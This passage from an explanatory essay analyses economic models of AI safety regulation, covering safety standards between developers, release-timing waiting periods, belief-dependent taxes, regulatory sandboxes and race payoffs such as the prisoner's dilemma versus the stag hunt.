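| Specialist's product must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 and 0.36 |
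| General developer must reach 2, final product 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 and 4 |

The product already exceeds the standard of 1.8, but introducing that standard lets the general developer stop spending on safety, because the law now forces the specialist to do the work. An analyst who took the developer's effort as a fixed sign of its concern for users would not foresee this. In the last row, strong standards for both companies have the opposite effect. Each company had been spending too little because it received only half of the revenue from its own effort. The standards guarantee that neither will leave the work to the other, and both earn more.

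Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs are quadratic and both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation, some weak standard backfires. The effect requires the general developer to move first and the specialist to build on its work. It doesn't occur when the standard applies only to the general developer. The proof also assumes that the specialist keeps the safety it inherits, but adapting a real model can weaken its safeguards.

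*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary preprint, argues that waiting periods may also have unintended effects. In its model, two firms develop systems that become better and safer with time, but the first to release takes 70% of the market in the main example. Each firm therefore wants to release just before the other. They release after 0.38 units of time, when quality is 32% of its maximum, although the best time for society is 2.64.

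Suppose a law makes firms announce a finished system and then wait before releasing it. Qi assumes that a firm must freeze its system when it announces it, much as a drug company cannot reformulate a drug during approval. Qi concludes that firms would announce earlier to keep the same release date. A wait of 0.19 would then cut quality from 32% to 17%. If firms could keep improving their systems during the wait, the law would raise quality instead.

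The conclusion does not seem to follow from the preprint's own formula. With a wait of Δ and a discount rate of r, a firm that announces at time a earns

e^(−r(a + Δ)) × value of the system at time a × market share.

The wait multiplies this by e^(−rΔ) regardless of when the firm announces, so it cannot change which announcement time is best. The firms should still announce at 0.38 and release the same quality later. The wait would lower quality only if firms had a reason to meet a fixed release date, such as a foreign rival that did not have to wait.

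The preprint's result for taxes is more secure. A tax equal to the harm delays release only from 0.38 to 0.78, because firms still gain by being first. The tax of 0.5 in the two-developer example fell short for the same reason. Qi finds that a minimum quality standard can move release to the best time if the regulator knows where to set it.

### Taxes when developers keep their beliefs private

A regulator that understands a developer's motives can still misjudge the effect of a tax, because the developer's response also depends on how dangerous it thinks its system is. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society and does not disclose its beliefs.

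Suppose a release would earn a developer 10 units. Society expects it to cause 12 units of harm to other people, while the developer expects 4. If the government charges for whatever harm occurs, the developer expects to pay 4 and releases the system. If the government charges three times the harm, the developer expects to pay 12 and does not release it. But the right multiple for a developer that expects 8 would be 1.5. A developer that expects 4 can therefore gain by claiming to expect 8. It would then be charged 1.5 times the harm, expect to pay 6, and release the system.

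Companies here have a reason to exaggerate their fears about the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) note this incentive to "feign pessimism" in an earlier version of the work. They add that a charge for actual harm also fails when the law limits a company's liability, because the company ignores any damage above the limit.

The government could instead fix the charge in advance at society's estimate of 12, which would stop the release whatever the developer believed. In a later version, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) find that such taxes can produce the right decision about full release but may lead to too much testing beforehand. An optimistic developer expects the test to bring society's estimate down, so it overvalues testing.

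Their remedy is approval in two stages. The regulator first allows a release or requires a trial with a limited number of users, and then uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the system widely or must withdraw it. The regulator acts on society's estimate of the risk, so it does not need to find out what the developer thinks. Financial regulators have used trials of this kind, called regulatory sandboxes, since 2015.

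This policy achieves the best outcome in the two later versions, which begin with a system that already exists. In the 2023 version, the developer also chose how innovative to make the system, and approval could not guarantee that it would choose well. All three versions have a single developer, with no race to release first. They also assume that the developer can reverse an early release, so the policy suits harms such as fraud or misinformation better than a catastrophe that could happen during the trial.

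### When the strategic model has the wrong payoffs

Replacing a planner with competing developers is no protection against error if the analyst gets their payoffs wrong. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, argues that this depends on the danger. Let G be the gain from winning, D the size of the loss in a catastrophe, and p the chance that the winner's AI causes one. If both sides pause, each gets 0. A side that builds while the other pauses expects

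(1 − p)G − pD,

which is positive only if p is below G/(G + D). If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the cutoff is 10%.

Below the cutoff, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would break an agreement to pause, so the agreement needs penalties. Above the cutoff, they face what game theorists call a stag hunt. Each prefers to pause as long as it is confident that the other will, but would race if the other did, so the agreement mainly needs verification. An analyst who mistook a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma might dismiss an agreement that inspections alone could sustain, and one who made the opposite mistake might rely on inspections to sustain an agreement that both sides would break.

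*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs on other grounds. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that people may overestimate what the winner would gain.

Published models also differ on whether a shared danger restrains developers. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, both sides suffer the same loss in a catastrophe, whoever causes it, so the loss cancels out when a developer compares going first with being overtaken. In Gan's model, a lab's only reason to slow down is that doing so lowers the total risk to its own stake. Convincing developers that they would lose more in a catastrophe would therefore have little effect in the first model but could slow the race in the second.

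### Testing a policy against several objectives

An analyst who cannot tell which objective is right can work out a policy's effect under each plausible one. For the two-developer example, the table gives the welfare that results under five objectives, including that of developers who each believe the world is better off when they lead:

| Objective of both developers | No policy | Cap at 1 | Tax of 1.5 | No reward for a lead |
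|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Welfare weight of 0.2 | 1.67 | 3 | 3 | 2.85 |
| Welfare weight of 0.5 | 2.67 | 3 | 3 | 2.96 |
| Welfare | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Welfare, plus 2 per unit of own lead | 1.67 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The tax works for any welfare weight. A developer that cares more about the public minds the tax less, since the public receives the revenue, but it also needs less incentive to slow down, and in this example the two effects cancel exactly. The tax doesn't slow developers who are convinced they ought to lead, unless it leaves them without enough money to buy chips. The analyst therefore doesn't need to measure the welfare weight before recommending the tax, but does need to find out whether the developers hold that conviction.

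The details of an objective can matter too. Suppose developers with a weight of 0.5 care about harm to the public but attach no value to the tax revenue. A tax of 1.5 would slow them to 0.67, and welfare would be 2.67, no better than with no tax.

The cap gives the best result in every row, but the table assumes that regulators can measure speed and that the analyst knows how much harm speed causes. Suppose that total harm, including the developers' share, is only a quarter as large as the analyst thinks. Without a cap, two profit-seekers would then choose a speed of 2.67, and welfare would be 5.33. A cap at 1 would reduce welfare to 4.5, while the best speed, 2, would raise it to 6.

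If the analyst cannot say which level of harm is more likely, they can compromise by using the regret criterion from Gan's single-lab model. With profit-seeking developers, a cap of about 1.41 has the smallest worst-case regret. It gives a welfare of 2.49 if harm is high and 5.49 if it is low. Each is about 0.5 below the best possible result for that level of harm, and better than the result with no cap.

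A regulator can also adjust a limit as evidence comes in. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) on sandboxes in which the regulator changes the permitted scale of a trial over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that such sandboxes are most robust when regulators are unsure how firms learn about their own systems.
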